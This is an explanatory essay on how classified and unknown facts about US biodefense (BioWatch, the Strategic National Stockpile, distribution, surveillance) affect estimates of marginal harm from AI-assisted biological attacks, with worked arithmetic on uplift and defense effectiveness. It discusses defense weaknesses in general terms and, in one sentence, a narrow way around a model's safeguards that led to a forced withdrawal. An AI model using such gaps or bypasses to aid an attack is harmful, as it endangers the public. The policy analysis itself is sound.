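# Secret Knowledge of Biodefense Gaps and Estimates of Harm from AI-Assisted Biological Attack

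## What biodefense consists of and which facts about it are secret

Biodefense consists of the detection, medical supplies and emergency response that governments maintain to limit harm from a biological attack, which is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin. The United States built much of its present system after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001. Federal departments buy the equipment and drugs, and state and local health authorities would carry out most of the response to an attack.

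Companies that build AI systems and researchers who study them now estimate how much harm a system could add by helping someone carry out a biological attack. Any such estimate contains an assumption, stated or not, about how many people these defenses would protect, and governments keep secret much of what they know about this. Whether someone without access to the secret information can still make a sound estimate depends on what the defenses are, which facts about them are secret, and which facts nobody knows.

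### The layers of defense

Air sampling comes first because it could in principle give warning before anyone falls ill. BioWatch, the federal program of air samplers in large cities, began in 2003. *Office of Health Affairs Has Not Implemented An Effective Privacy Management Program* (2017), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reports that it had about 600 detectors and collection devices in more than 30 cities. Workers take the samples to designated laboratories every day, where technicians look for the genetic material of particular organisms. When a verified positive meets the program's criteria, officials declare a "BioWatch Actionable Result". This does not establish that there was an attack, and according to the program, the results it had declared up to 2017 came from the environment. Health officials and federal agencies then work out whether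 there was a release and how far it spread, agree on a response, and pass control to the local jurisdiction.

Disease surveillance relies on people who are already sick. Doctors and laboratories report certain diagnoses to health departments, and analysts look for unusual clusters in data from emergency rooms and other sources. Surveillance is meant to catch outbreaks, natural or deliberate, that air samplers missed, and then to track their spread.

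Medical countermeasures are the drugs, vaccines, tests and devices that doctors would use against a biological or similar threat. Many have no large commercial market, so the federal government decides which ones it needs and pays for them. The procedure is public and set out in the U.S. Code. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines which agents present a material threat to the population. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) then assesses how exposure to each would affect public health and decides which ones require a countermeasure. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office within HHS, funds late-stage development, from testing to commercial-scale manufacturing. HHS may buy a product before regulators approve it if the data support a reasonable expectation of approval within ten years.

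Many of these products go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs, vaccines and supplies for health emergencies. In *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Gottron and Wyatt (2023) describe where the stock is kept and how it is released. Most of it sits in warehouses around the country. Vendors hold some of it, and local sites keep caches of items that people would need before a delivery could arrive. A small part is in ready-packed containers, which officials plan to get anywhere in the United States within 12 hours of a decision to send them. A state, local, tribal or territorial health authority asks for supplies, and HHS may fill the request in full, in part or not at all.

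Distribution is a separate layer because stockpiled drugs protect people only after they reach them. Each jurisdiction must maintain its own plans to receive, store and hand out supplies, and it bears the costs while it holds them. Federal grants pay for some of the training.

The rest of biodefense is emergency response by hospitals that treat the ill, officials who tell the public what to do, first responders, and investigators who look for the attacker. Each city in the BioWatch program has a committee of local and outside partners that meets to review its plans. Federal partners include the FBI, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Environmental Protection Agency.

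The layers of biodefense depend on one another. Early warning helps only if a treatment exists and local workers can get it to people in time, and a full stockpile helps less if nobody recognizes the outbreak for a week. An outsider therefore cannot judge the strength of the whole defense from any one layer, even one that the government has described in detail.

### Uplift and marginal harm

People who study AI and biological risk use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. Those tools include search engines and textbooks, so a system that only repeats information available from those sources gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. As an invented example, if one person in a hundred would complete a task with ordinary tools and two in a hundred would complete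 it with the system, the uplift is one percentage point, which could also correctly be described as a doubling.

Marginal harm is the expected harm with the AI system available minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Researchers can measure at least part of uplift by giving volunteers a harmless stand-in task and comparing those who have the system with those who do not. Estimating marginal harm requires much more, including estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed, and how many victims there would be after detectors, drugs and hospitals had limited the harm.

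Defense effectiveness is the share of an attack's harm that biodefense would avert. Two analysts with the same estimate of uplift can reach very different estimates of marginal harm because they disagree about defense effectiveness.

### Classified, sensitive and unknown

A fact about biodefense can be missing from the open record for quite different reasons, and an outsider often cannot tell which reason applies.

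Some facts about biodefense are classified. An official with the proper authority has formally judged that their release would damage national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see them.

A larger and less clearly defined body of material is sensitive but unclassified. Agencies withhold it from the public under rules other than classification and put a warning label on it. BioWatch officials told DHS OIG that they treat positive results this way, marking them "For Official Use Only". A 2010 presidential order set out to replace the many labels of this kind with a single category, controlled unclassified information. Unlike with classified material, a city health officer or contractor whose job requires the information can read it without a security clearance.

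Some facts about biodefense are unknown even to people with clearances. No one has carried out a large airborne biological attack on an American city, so any figure for how well the whole system would perform rests on exercises, models and experience with natural outbreaks. Other information is missing because no one produced it. Gottron and Wyatt report that the interagency group that advises on the stockpile did not perform the annual reviews that the law required for fiscal years 2017 to 2019, so there were no reviews for those years to read, classified or not.

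The federal government does not hold all of the sensitive material. Local jurisdictions write their own response plans, and one official told the DHS auditors that they guard those plans closely. "The secret record" is therefore a loose term for material divided between federal agencies and city health departments, and a federal analyst with every clearance may not have seen the local part.

### The legal grounds

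Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the damage an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall within one of the order's listed subjects, two of which bear on biodefense: scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and plans that relate to national security.

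Two other rules in the order matter to anyone judging defenses from outside. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the items together reveal something that meets the standard for classification and that none of them reveals alone. Officials may not classify anything to conceal inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. It is hard for outsiders to check how faithfully officials follow the second rule, because outsiders can't see the classified information.

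Federal agencies need a different legal ground to withhold unclassified material, because anyone may request their records under the Freedom of Information Act. One of the act's exemptions covers information that another statute specifically protects, and Congress has passed two such provisions for biodefense.

The first concerns BARDA and HHS more widely. Under the U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority*, the exemption extends to information about HHS programs that meets two conditions at once. It could compromise national security, and it would reveal "significant and not otherwise publicly known vulnerabilities" of existing medical or public health defenses. The information must also belong to one of the following kinds:

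- technical data or scientific information from BARDA's advanced research and development;
- details about the security, staff, materials and methods of high-containment laboratories that work with dangerous agents;
- security and vulnerability assessments.

Until 2019 only the BARDA data were on this list. That year Congress added the laboratories and the assessments, which broadened a narrow protection for research results to cover official judgments about weak points. It also told HHS to review at least every five years whether withheld information should stay secret, and to report annually to two congressional committees on how often it had used the power to withhold.

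An official edition of the U.S. Code gives the BARDA provision's expiry date as January 19, 2024, but a commercially published copy that includes later amendments gives December 31, 2026. According to the commercial copy's notes, Congress changed the date seven times from November 2023 on, sometimes by only a few weeks, and left the rest of the provision unchanged. If the provision lapsed, agencies could still classify material that met the classification standard, and the other exemptions would remain.

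The second provision, on the stockpile, has no expiry date. The U.S. Code bars federal agencies from releasing, in response to a Freedom of Information request, the location of stockpiled materials or any other information about the stockpile's contents or deployment capability "that could compromise national security". The ban on releasing locations is absolute, but the ban on releasing information about contents and deployment depends on a judgment about harm, so agencies can and do publish a good deal about the stockpile in general terms. Gottron and Wyatt note that current law does not require HHS to publish the contents, and that the warehouse locations are not public.

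But the stockpile law also requires HHS to have a process for publishing its assessments of whether suitable countermeasures are available for specific threats, though HHS may withhold whatever, in the Secretary's judgment, would "tend to reveal public health vulnerabilities". This is a reasonable compromise for citizens who want to know that someone is doing the work, but it is less useful to analysts, who need to know the weak points to judge how well the defenses would hold.

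### Why agencies hide weaknesses

The argument for secrecy is that an attacker can read a published assessment and choose whatever the defenses handle badly, whereas publishing a map of low levees does not make the next storm any worse. Publication would also save the attacker the work of finding the weakness and the risk of being detected while looking for it. Tom Ridge, who oversaw the launch of BioWatch as the first Secretary of Homeland Security and later denounced the program as ineffective, said after its data was exposed, "Advertising your vulnerabilities is never a good thing."

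The argument for secrecy is strongest for specific facts, such as which threat or place a gap involves, and much weaker for general ones. An attacker learns little from hearing that auditors think a program underperforms, but legislators and taxpayers need to know it. The open record roughly follows this division, since it includes general criticism but not particulars.

Outsiders cannot tell from secrecy alone whether the defenses are better or worse than they look. The law singles out weaknesses for concealment, but auditors look for faults and publish what they can, and the executive order lets officials classify capabilities as well as vulnerabilities. A sensor or drug that works better than the public believes could also be secret.

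### Where the line blurs

When a subject is secret, auditors write a full report for officials and legislators, then issue a second version without the sensitive details so that the public can learn something about it. Congress requires this by law for the stockpile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, must review the stockpile's contents and management every five years. It must give the responsible committees an unclassified version of its report within six months of completing the classified one.

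The amount of an audit that becomes public varies widely. Nextgov's *DHS Research Wing Remains Vulnerable to Insider Threats* (2018) describes an extreme case from outside biodefense. The DHS inspector general spent six months examining whether employees and contractors could undermine critical systems in the department's science and technology branch. The office classified all nine of its recommendations and gave the public a one-page summary. Other audits are published nearly in full. Readers of public versions usually learn that a problem exists and roughly how seriously the auditors took it, but its size and details are the first things removed.

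The BioWatch website is the clearest example of biodefense information that should have been secret but was poorly protected. Starting in 2007, the program shared information among federal, state and local officials through a web portal on a .org address outside the DHS firewall. SecurityInfoWatch's *Sensitive data from DHS bioterror defense program was easily accessible online*, a reprint of a 2019 *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the portal held the locations of at least some samplers, test results, a list of the agents that the system could detect, and response plans. Users needed a username and password, but anyone could find the site with a search engine.

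The site was still outside the firewall because local officials had objected when DHS officials considered moving it years earlier. They did not want their response plans on a federal server where other government officials could read them without their knowledge or consent. As a result, the plans were less protected from everyone else.

Harry Jackson, an information security manager assigned to BioWatch in 2016, demanded that the program stop using the portal, arguing that it held classified information. In November 2016, a complaint to the inspector general's hotline made the same allegation. DHS security staff examined the site that December and again in the spring of 2017, and found flaws they rated critical and high-risk. The DHS OIG audit, published in November 2017, was about privacy, so it dealt mainly with the names and work addresses of the portal's users, but it also noted that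 sensitive test results had been stored on an untrusted site for a decade. DHS staff reported finding no classified information on the portal.

That last finding can easily mislead, because it concerns the material's formal status, not how damaging its release would be. In a recorded conference call, Larry Fluty, a senior official in the office that ran BioWatch, said that classifying the data would have meant security clearances for some 1,000 local officials who helped to gather and analyze it. "It was determined from a policy standpoint that that can't happen," he said. If that account is right, the data stayed unclassified at least partly because classification was impractical, so an outsider can't safely assume that unclassified facts are fairly harmless.

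Officials also disagreed about how much the exposure mattered. Michael Walter, the program's manager, argued on the same call that the samplers are in plain sight and that knowing their locations would not undermine a system designed to detect a massive attack. James McDonnell, who later oversaw the DHS office that includes BioWatch, told the *Times* that the data were not important enough to threaten national security. Jackson disagreed and published his criticisms in a journal. DHS suspended his clearance, then reinstated it with a warning. The data's value to an attacker also depends on how well BioWatch works, and GAO had concluded in 2015 that officials could not count on it to detect an attack.

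Nobody can now determine whether anyone stole the data. The security audit found no sign of protective monitoring on the site. A scan detected a possible break-in attempt that the auditors could not confirm, and DHS officials acknowledged that they do not know whether hackers ever gained access.

Government Executive's *The Government’s Bioterror-Response Website May Be Leaking Sensitive Data* (2018) reported that the portal was still in use a year after the audit and that the inspector general had closed seven of the audit's eleven recommendations. The inspector general's office declined to say which four remained open. DHS shut the site down in May 2019, after moving the data behind a federal firewall.

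The table sorts the layers by category. Its last column may be wrong in places, because a fact that looks unknown from outside may be known to someone who cannot disclose it.

| Layer | Public | Withheld | Unknown, as far as the open record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air sampling | Purpose, approximate scale, general audit findings | Official records of sampler sites, detailed results | Performance in a real attack |
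| Disease surveillance | Types of reporting, summary figures on illness | Patient records, vulnerability assessments | Time to recognize a deliberate outbreak |
| Medical countermeasures | Development programs, approved products, budgets | Research data that would expose a weakness, sensitive stockpile details | Benefit in a mass emergency |
| Distribution | Request procedure, general delivery goals | Warehouse locations, sensitive deployment details | Speed of local hand-out under pressure |
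| Emergency response | Agency roles, general guidance | Many local plans, security assessments | Behavior of the public, strain on hospitals |

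## Three views on whether the estimates can be trusted

Some people think outsiders can't soundly estimate how much harm AI could add to a biological attack without knowing the secret facts about biodefense, so security agencies must make the estimate or at least check it. Others think public evidence is enough for the decisions that AI developers face. There is also reason to doubt that anyone knows how well the defenses would work, in which case access to secrets would not help much.

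Published work does not divide neatly into these three views. Writers on AI and biology often discuss secret information, but they nearly always mean information about attackers, and few discuss what governments know about their own detectors and stockpiles. The case for each view therefore draws on several writers, and some people and companies support more than one view.

### The case that outsiders need classified knowledge

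Nobody can judge how much risk a new danger adds without looking at existing defenses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about AI models that anyone can download, sets out a framework for checking claims of danger. The framework covers the risk that existed before the models, the existing defenses, the evidence of added risk, and the assumptions behind the claim. The paper applies it to biosecurity work by Gopal and colleagues (2023) and faults that work for containing "no analysis of how effective existing defenses (such as controls on procurement) would be". The same reasoning applies to biodefense, although procurement controls are meant to stop an attacker from getting materials and biodefense limits the harm after a release.

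Outsiders who assume a value for defense effectiveness rely on a record that officials have edited, so someone who can see the full record should supply or correct that value.

Writers who call for classified access argue, with some force, that outsiders cannot understand the threat without classified help, but they do not combine the steps above into an argument about defenses. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman 2026) makes the fullest case. Hersman directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and is now at GovAI, an AI policy research organization. She writes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that companies and governments already have ways to share information about them, while biological cases are rare and have no such arrangements. Knowledge of how hostile actors try to get and use dangerous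 AI capabilities stays, in her words, "locked behind highly classified walls".

Hersman wants a permanent center where company and agency staff with security clearances would share intelligence and run "classified, threat-informed evaluations of frontier models" (the most capable AI systems). She adds that the law discourages companies from passing on what they find, because a company that transmits findings covered by export controls risks civil penalties and criminal liability.

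Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, think that as a result companies have concentrated on a single scenario, the lone terrorist with a pandemic virus, and have paid much less attention to states, organized groups and other kinds of weapon. They argue that AI companies and their advisers can't correct this alone because "they lack the classified intelligence" about who poses a threat. They also suggest that some companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because those companies lack classified data, but they offer no evidence for this, and commercial pressure would explain the retreat at least as well.

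Other organizations have reached similar conclusions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the private sector lacks national security expertise. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence send threat information to industry at suitable classification levels. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that developers need "biological threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards".

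The most widely read statements are in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, and its successor. The 2025 edition says that biological and chemical risks are harder to assess because key evidence is often classified, and because confidentiality agreements and the fear of drawing attention to more promising ways of making weapons keep other information from being published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that relevant data are often classified, "particularly when it relates to the use of AI systems by state actors", and that this gap adds to the uncertainty about how large the risk is.

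The 2026 edition also says that researchers who run a realistic study of AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. This is one reason they often use harmless stand-in tasks. Some of the missing evidence is therefore not in any secret file, because collecting it might be illegal.

### Secrets about attackers and secrets about defenses

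Almost all the calls for access to secret information concern information about attackers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by the developer of the Claude models, is typical. It says governments have special knowledge of "the plans and intentions of threat actors". That knowledge is real and useful, but it would not show whether a city could hand out antibiotics in time.

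| | Secrets about attackers | Secrets about defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who wants to carry out an attack, what they have tried, how they use AI | How well detection, medical supplies and emergency response would perform |
| Main holders | Intelligence agencies | DHS, HHS, state and local health authorities |
| Place in an estimate of marginal harm | Number of attempts and chance that each succeeds | Share of the harm that defenses would avert |
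| Main danger if they leak | Exposure of sources, so that attackers change their behavior | Exposure of weak points, so that attackers aim for them |

People who confuse secret information about attackers with secret information about defenses can draw the wrong conclusion about what access would achieve. If a company's biologists received clearances and a full briefing on terrorist groups, they could choose better test questions and block the right requests, and their estimate of how often someone would attempt an attack might improve a great deal. The briefing would not improve their assumption about how well defenses work.

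The institutions that advocates of access propose would not necessarily fix this. Hersman proposes a center modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center that would combine the National Security Agency's technical skills with the Central Intelligence Agency's analysis. She does not mention HHS, which manages the stockpile, or the city health departments that would distribute it. The center would also transmit "detection and warning data for crisis scenarios", which is the closest her proposal comes to biodefense, but data needed during an emergency are different from an assessment, made beforehand, of how well the response would go.

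The word "defense" can be confusing because it sometimes includes ordinary obstacles to an attack. In its post on biological risk, Anthropic describes the difficulty of getting materials and equipment as a "passive" biodefense, which cheaper DNA synthesis and standardized laboratory kits may have weakened. These barriers limit how many attacks succeed, but outsiders can study many of them from price lists and the scientific literature, so the argument from secrecy is much weaker here than for detectors or stockpiles.

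A sound estimate would still need both kinds of secret, because defenses work better against some attacks than others. To estimate the harm, analysts would have to know which attack to expect and how well the defenses would work against it. The strongest version of this view therefore requires analysts who can see both intelligence on attackers and assessments of defenses, and who also understand what current AI models can do, and there may be very few such people.

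### The case that public evidence is enough

Developers have added safeguards without waiting for an estimate of total harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added safeguards that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of harmful information about weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

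Other companies acted similarly in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI treated two of its systems as having "High" biological capability while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence, and Google DeepMind took extra measures after one of its models set off an early warning in the company's safety framework. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies require.

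The reasoning behind these decisions does not depend on the secret record. The developer asks whether the model gives a novice significantly more help than the internet does. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

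Anthropic concedes that written plans are a weak substitute for laboratory work. Its 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight participants carried out basic procedures, found no evidence that the model helped, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. More classified information about air samplers would not have changed that result.

This view also holds that the estimates can leave out defenses, because a model that increases the number of successful attacks increases expected harm unless defenses would stop practically all of it. Outsiders can rule out defenses that strong without secret information. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on open sources to call outbreak detection "too reactive", because health systems often recognize a threat only after it has begun to spread. GAO's published doubts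 about BioWatch support the same conclusion. A developer who knows that the defenses are imperfect and that a model helps novices has a reason to add safeguards, especially if they inconvenience few legitimate users.

Not everyone who relies on public evidence is worried. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed publicly available research and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. In two of the studies they reviewed, with 45 and 100 participants, AI gave no statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. A third, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge the claim. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the conclusion is weak evidence about current ones.

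That shows a real weakness of public evidence, which goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, one of whom observed that the research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. But a delay in publishing tests is a different problem from secrecy, and developers can at least test their own models before release.

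Peppin and colleagues also wanted researchers to analyze every step an attack requires, including materials, skills and laboratory access, whereas most studies had looked only at information. The steps they describe end when the attacker releases the organism, so even this more complete analysis would leave out what detectors, drugs and hospitals do afterwards.

The argument for caution is strongest when precautions impose little burden. It is much less helpful when a government is deciding whether to take a model off the market. Hersman describes one such case, over cyber risk. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company objected that the government was responding to a narrow way around its safeguards. Anthropic restored access at the end of the month. Officials considering an equally drastic step over biological risk will need some idea of how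 much harm it would prevent, and "we can't rule it out" doesn't give them one. The standard of ruling out risk also stops being useful for comparing models once every new model fails to meet it.

### The case that nobody knows

Governments can keep secret only what they know or believe, and they probably do not know how much of an attack's harm their defenses would prevent. They can draw on exercises, models and natural outbreaks, but there has been no large airborne attack on an American city, so even classified models have not been tested against one.

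This view has no single advocate, and parts of it come from people who were making other points. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, called the assessment of whether biological weapons will threaten national security "fraught with uncertainty". They were writing about the likelihood of an attack, and intelligence agencies might be expected to know more about that than about how well untried defenses would perform. Anthropic similarly acknowledges, in a footnote to its post on biological risk, that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

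The Federation of American Scientists' summary gives a reason to expect the same problem on the defensive side. The participants, who were mainly concerned with testing AI, pointed out that biological data are uneven and vary with place and environment. BioWatch has run into this variation, and the summary describes false positives, often triggered by naturally occurring microbes, that undermined trust in the program. A government could know precisely how a detector behaves in a laboratory and keep that secret, but the laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the detector behaves in a city.

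People with clearances can also lack the scientific information they need to assess a threat. Belfer Center research on the controversy over publishing H5N1 bird flu experiments found that key intelligence units responsible for assessing threats from the life sciences did not have the scientific manuscripts or access to the advisory board's deliberations. The board controlled the critical information and drove the analysis of the threat.

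If this is right, having a security agency make the estimate could make matters worse. Readers would give an official figure more weight, although it might rest on the same guess about defenses an outsider would make. Fewer people could check the reasoning, so an error could go uncorrected for longer.

But an agency that can't say what share of the harm its defenses would avert might still know that a particular drug would arrive too late to matter, or that a detector had failed a simple test. Because the layers of defense depend on one another, one such fact could limit how well the whole system would perform against a given threat. An outsider without that fact might expect the system to perform much better. The claim that nobody knows how well the defenses would work is therefore a better argument against precise estimates than for ignoring the secret record.

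Someone who thinks the effectiveness of defenses can't be known has a reason to act on public evidence about uplift, which researchers can at least partly measure. That belief is harder to combine with the demand that security agencies approve every estimate, unless the agencies would be checking something other than the defenses. Anthropic's post contains a little of all three views. In it, the company describes precautionary safeguards, asks for help from governments that know more about attackers, and acknowledges doubt about whether the size of the risk can be estimated.

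### The questions that divide the views

The disagreement comes down to three questions.

Whether an estimate needs to account for how well defenses work depends on its purpose. A developer can leave defenses out when asking whether a model makes a successful attack more likely, but anyone who publishes a figure for expected deaths has to include them. Comparing two threats without this information is also risky, since defenses may work much better against one than the other. Some of the disagreement over outsiders' estimates is only apparent, because people who think the estimates are unsound usually have the size of the harm in mind, while people who trust public evidence are usually thinking about a decision on safeguards.

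Demanding classified access makes sense only if the secret record contains something better than an informed guess. Outsiders can partly check this by reading public audits and looking at how earlier assessments made with classified access turned out. They should also specify which part of government they mean when they ask what the government knows, since no single agency holds the whole record.

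Three sources propose ways to use secret information without publishing its sensitive details. Hersman suggests "tear line" products, versions of an intelligence report that officials write at a lower level of classification so that more people can read them. The roundtable participants recommended publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) similarly promises to publish high-level results where this creates no information hazard, and asks governments to create secure environments for evaluation.

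Some private channels already operate. Meserole (2026) testified to policymakers that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains one for information about AI capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let federal officials evaluate new models before release. These arrangements cover threats and model capabilities, and would need to change to include what agencies know about defenses.

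Defense secrets are hard to use even in private, because a decision based on them can reveal them. If officials told a developer to restrict one biological topic far more tightly than a similar one, the developer might reasonably infer that defenses were weaker in that area. Officials could avoid this by giving a single verdict on the whole model, but the developer would then have to accept it without seeing the reasons.

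## How the strength of defenses enters an estimate of marginal harm

Detectors and drugs affect the number of deaths that an AI model would add, but not the number of successful attacks. Simple multiplication gives the size of the effect on deaths.

Analysts often estimate expected yearly harm as the number of attempts in a year (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), times the harm from each success. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this product for both cyberattacks and biological attacks. Harm per success is a single number in their equations, so it already includes whatever defenses do. To see the defenses separately, write it as H × (1 − d), where H is the harm a successful attack would do with no biodefense at all and d is defense effectiveness:

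Expected yearly harm = N × P × H × (1 − d)

The last factor, 1 − d, is the share of the harm that defenses don't prevent. "Success" has to mean a release that would hurt people if nobody detected it or treated those exposed. If an analyst also counts escaping detection as part of success, P already accounts for some of the defenses, and including detection in d counts it twice.

Suppose that N × P is 0.001 a year, an average of one successful attack every thousand years, and that H is 100,000 deaths. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. With no defenses, the average would be 100 deaths a year, though in almost every year nobody would die. If d is 0.8, each successful attack kills 20,000 people and the average is 20 deaths a year. An AI system that triples N × P raises that average to 60. If d is only 0.2, the same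 tripling raises the average from 80 deaths a year to 240.

Harm triples in both cases. But marginal harm is 40 deaths a year with the strong defenses and 160 with the weak ones.

### When defense effectiveness cancels

Call the factor by which AI multiplies N × P the uplift ratio, u, which is 3 in the example. Dividing harm with AI by harm without it leaves only u, because N, P, H and 1 − d appear in both. Subtracting one from the other gives marginal harm:

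Marginal harm = (u − 1) × N × P × H × (1 − d)

Here N and P are the values without AI, and no terms cancel. The ratio is independent of d only if d is the same with and without the AI system and is less than 1, since perfect defenses would leave no harm to compare.

The ratio is therefore much safer to claim, both because of secrecy and because nobody inside or outside government has good figures for the other terms. Anterola and colleagues point out that for cyberattacks an analyst can check all three terms of the usual product against records of real incidents, but for sophisticated biological attacks there are practically no incidents to check against. They assign no values to N or H for biology. The minimum standard they hope developers will eventually share is an uplift ratio, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, which would not depend on d.

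Developers' thresholds for extra safeguards differ in whether applying them requires a value for d. According to the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, the test in OpenAI's 2025 framework is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, which OpenAI can judge without a value for d. The test in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is whether the help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which, taken literally, requires at least a rough value for d.

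How much an error in d matters depends on how good the defenses are. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts marginal harm by a factor of four, which is not large by the standards of the field. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not uncommon even in mature risk assessments. If the frequency of attacks could be ten times higher or lower than the analyst's guess, learning d exactly would still leave a very wide range of possible deaths. But errors in d matter much more as defenses approach perfection, because harm is proportional to 1 − d, the share that gets through. With the other inputs equal, values of 0.9 and 0.99 for d imply estimates of deaths that differ by a factor of ten.

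An outsider can also leave defenses out and present the result as an upper limit. With d at zero, marginal harm in the example is 200 deaths a year. This overstates the true figure by a quarter if d is 0.2 and by a factor of five if d is 0.8. The estimate is legitimate as long as the reader knows it is an upper limit and AI does not change d.

### When AI changes the defenses too

AI might also make the defenses less effective, for instance by helping an attacker choose a threat they handle badly. Suppose the system triples N × P as before and d falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Expected harm rises ninefold, from 20 deaths a year to 180, because successful attacks are three times as frequent and the share of harm that gets through in each one triples from 0.2 to 0.6.

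A laboratory trial could have measured the tripling of success perfectly and still understated the change in harm by a factor of three. Trials with volunteers end long before anyone would use a detector or a stockpile, so they provide no evidence about whether d has changed. The ceiling of 200 deaths a year also fails here, because marginal harm would be 280 deaths a year if AI made strong defenses completely useless.

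A given fall in d increases harm proportionally more when d starts high. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 triples the share of harm that gets through, while a fall from 0.4 to zero increases it by only two thirds. A country with excellent defenses therefore has more reason to ask whether AI could undermine them than a country with poor ones.

AI could also help the defenders. If better surveillance and faster drug development raised d from 0.8 to 0.9 while N × P tripled, harm would rise only from 20 to 30 deaths a year. Raising d to about 0.93 would cancel the tripling. Anterola and colleagues leave AI's benefit to defenders out of their main cyber estimate and acknowledge that the result is therefore gross rather than net harm.

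| Effect of AI on defenses | d without AI | d with AI | Deaths a year without AI | Deaths a year with AI | Ratio | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, strong defenses | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 40 |
| None, weak defenses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80 | 240 | 3 | 160 |
| Weakens them | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 180 | 9 | 160 |
| Strengthens them | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 10 |

### Whether learning the answer would change a decision

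An estimate can be badly wrong without causing a bad decision. Decision analysts test for this by calculating the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning how an uncertain matter turns out before choosing. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report on risk assessment at the Environmental Protection Agency, sets out the procedure. The analyst first finds the best option given what the decision-maker knows now. Then, for each possible finding of further research, the analyst works out whether a different option would be better, and by how much. The value of the research is the average of those gains, weighted by how likely each finding is. A finding that leaves the preferred option unchanged counts as zero.

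Suppose that officials could remove all of the model's marginal harm by restricting it, and that they think the burden on legitimate users is justified if the restriction prevents at least 10 deaths a year. The restriction prevents 40 deaths a year if d is 0.8 and 160 if d is 0.2. They should restrict the model in either case, so learning which value is right would not help them decide. The decision would change only if d were above 0.95, and public evidence might be enough to rule that out.

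Now suppose that the restriction is much more burdensome, perhaps because it blocks useful medical research, and is worth imposing only if it prevents at least 80 deaths a year. The officials should then impose it only if d is 0.6 or lower. If they think 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, the restriction prevents 100 deaths a year on average, 20 more than the minimum, so they should impose it. If they could learn d first, they would impose it at 0.2, for a net gain of 80, and not at 0.8, for a net gain of zero. The average gain would be 40 instead of 20, so the information is worth the equivalent of 20 deaths a year. They would only need to know whether d was above 0.6. Learning that it was 0.7 rather than 0.8 would not change their decision.

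This calculation assumes that AI does not change d. If officials learned from a secret file that d was 0.8 and dropped the restriction, they would be making a serious mistake if the model could reduce d to 0.4, because marginal harm would then be 160. They would need to know how well the defenses would work against an attacker who had the model, and a file written before the model existed may not include that information.

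California's SB 53 provides a more realistic case. It requires developers to address catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If an undefended attack would kill 100,000, defenses would have to avert more than 99.9 percent of the deaths to reduce the toll to 50, so applying the definition to an attack that large doesn't require a precise value of d. For an attack that would kill 100 people without defenses, d matters a great deal, because the toll falls to 50 when d is 0.5.

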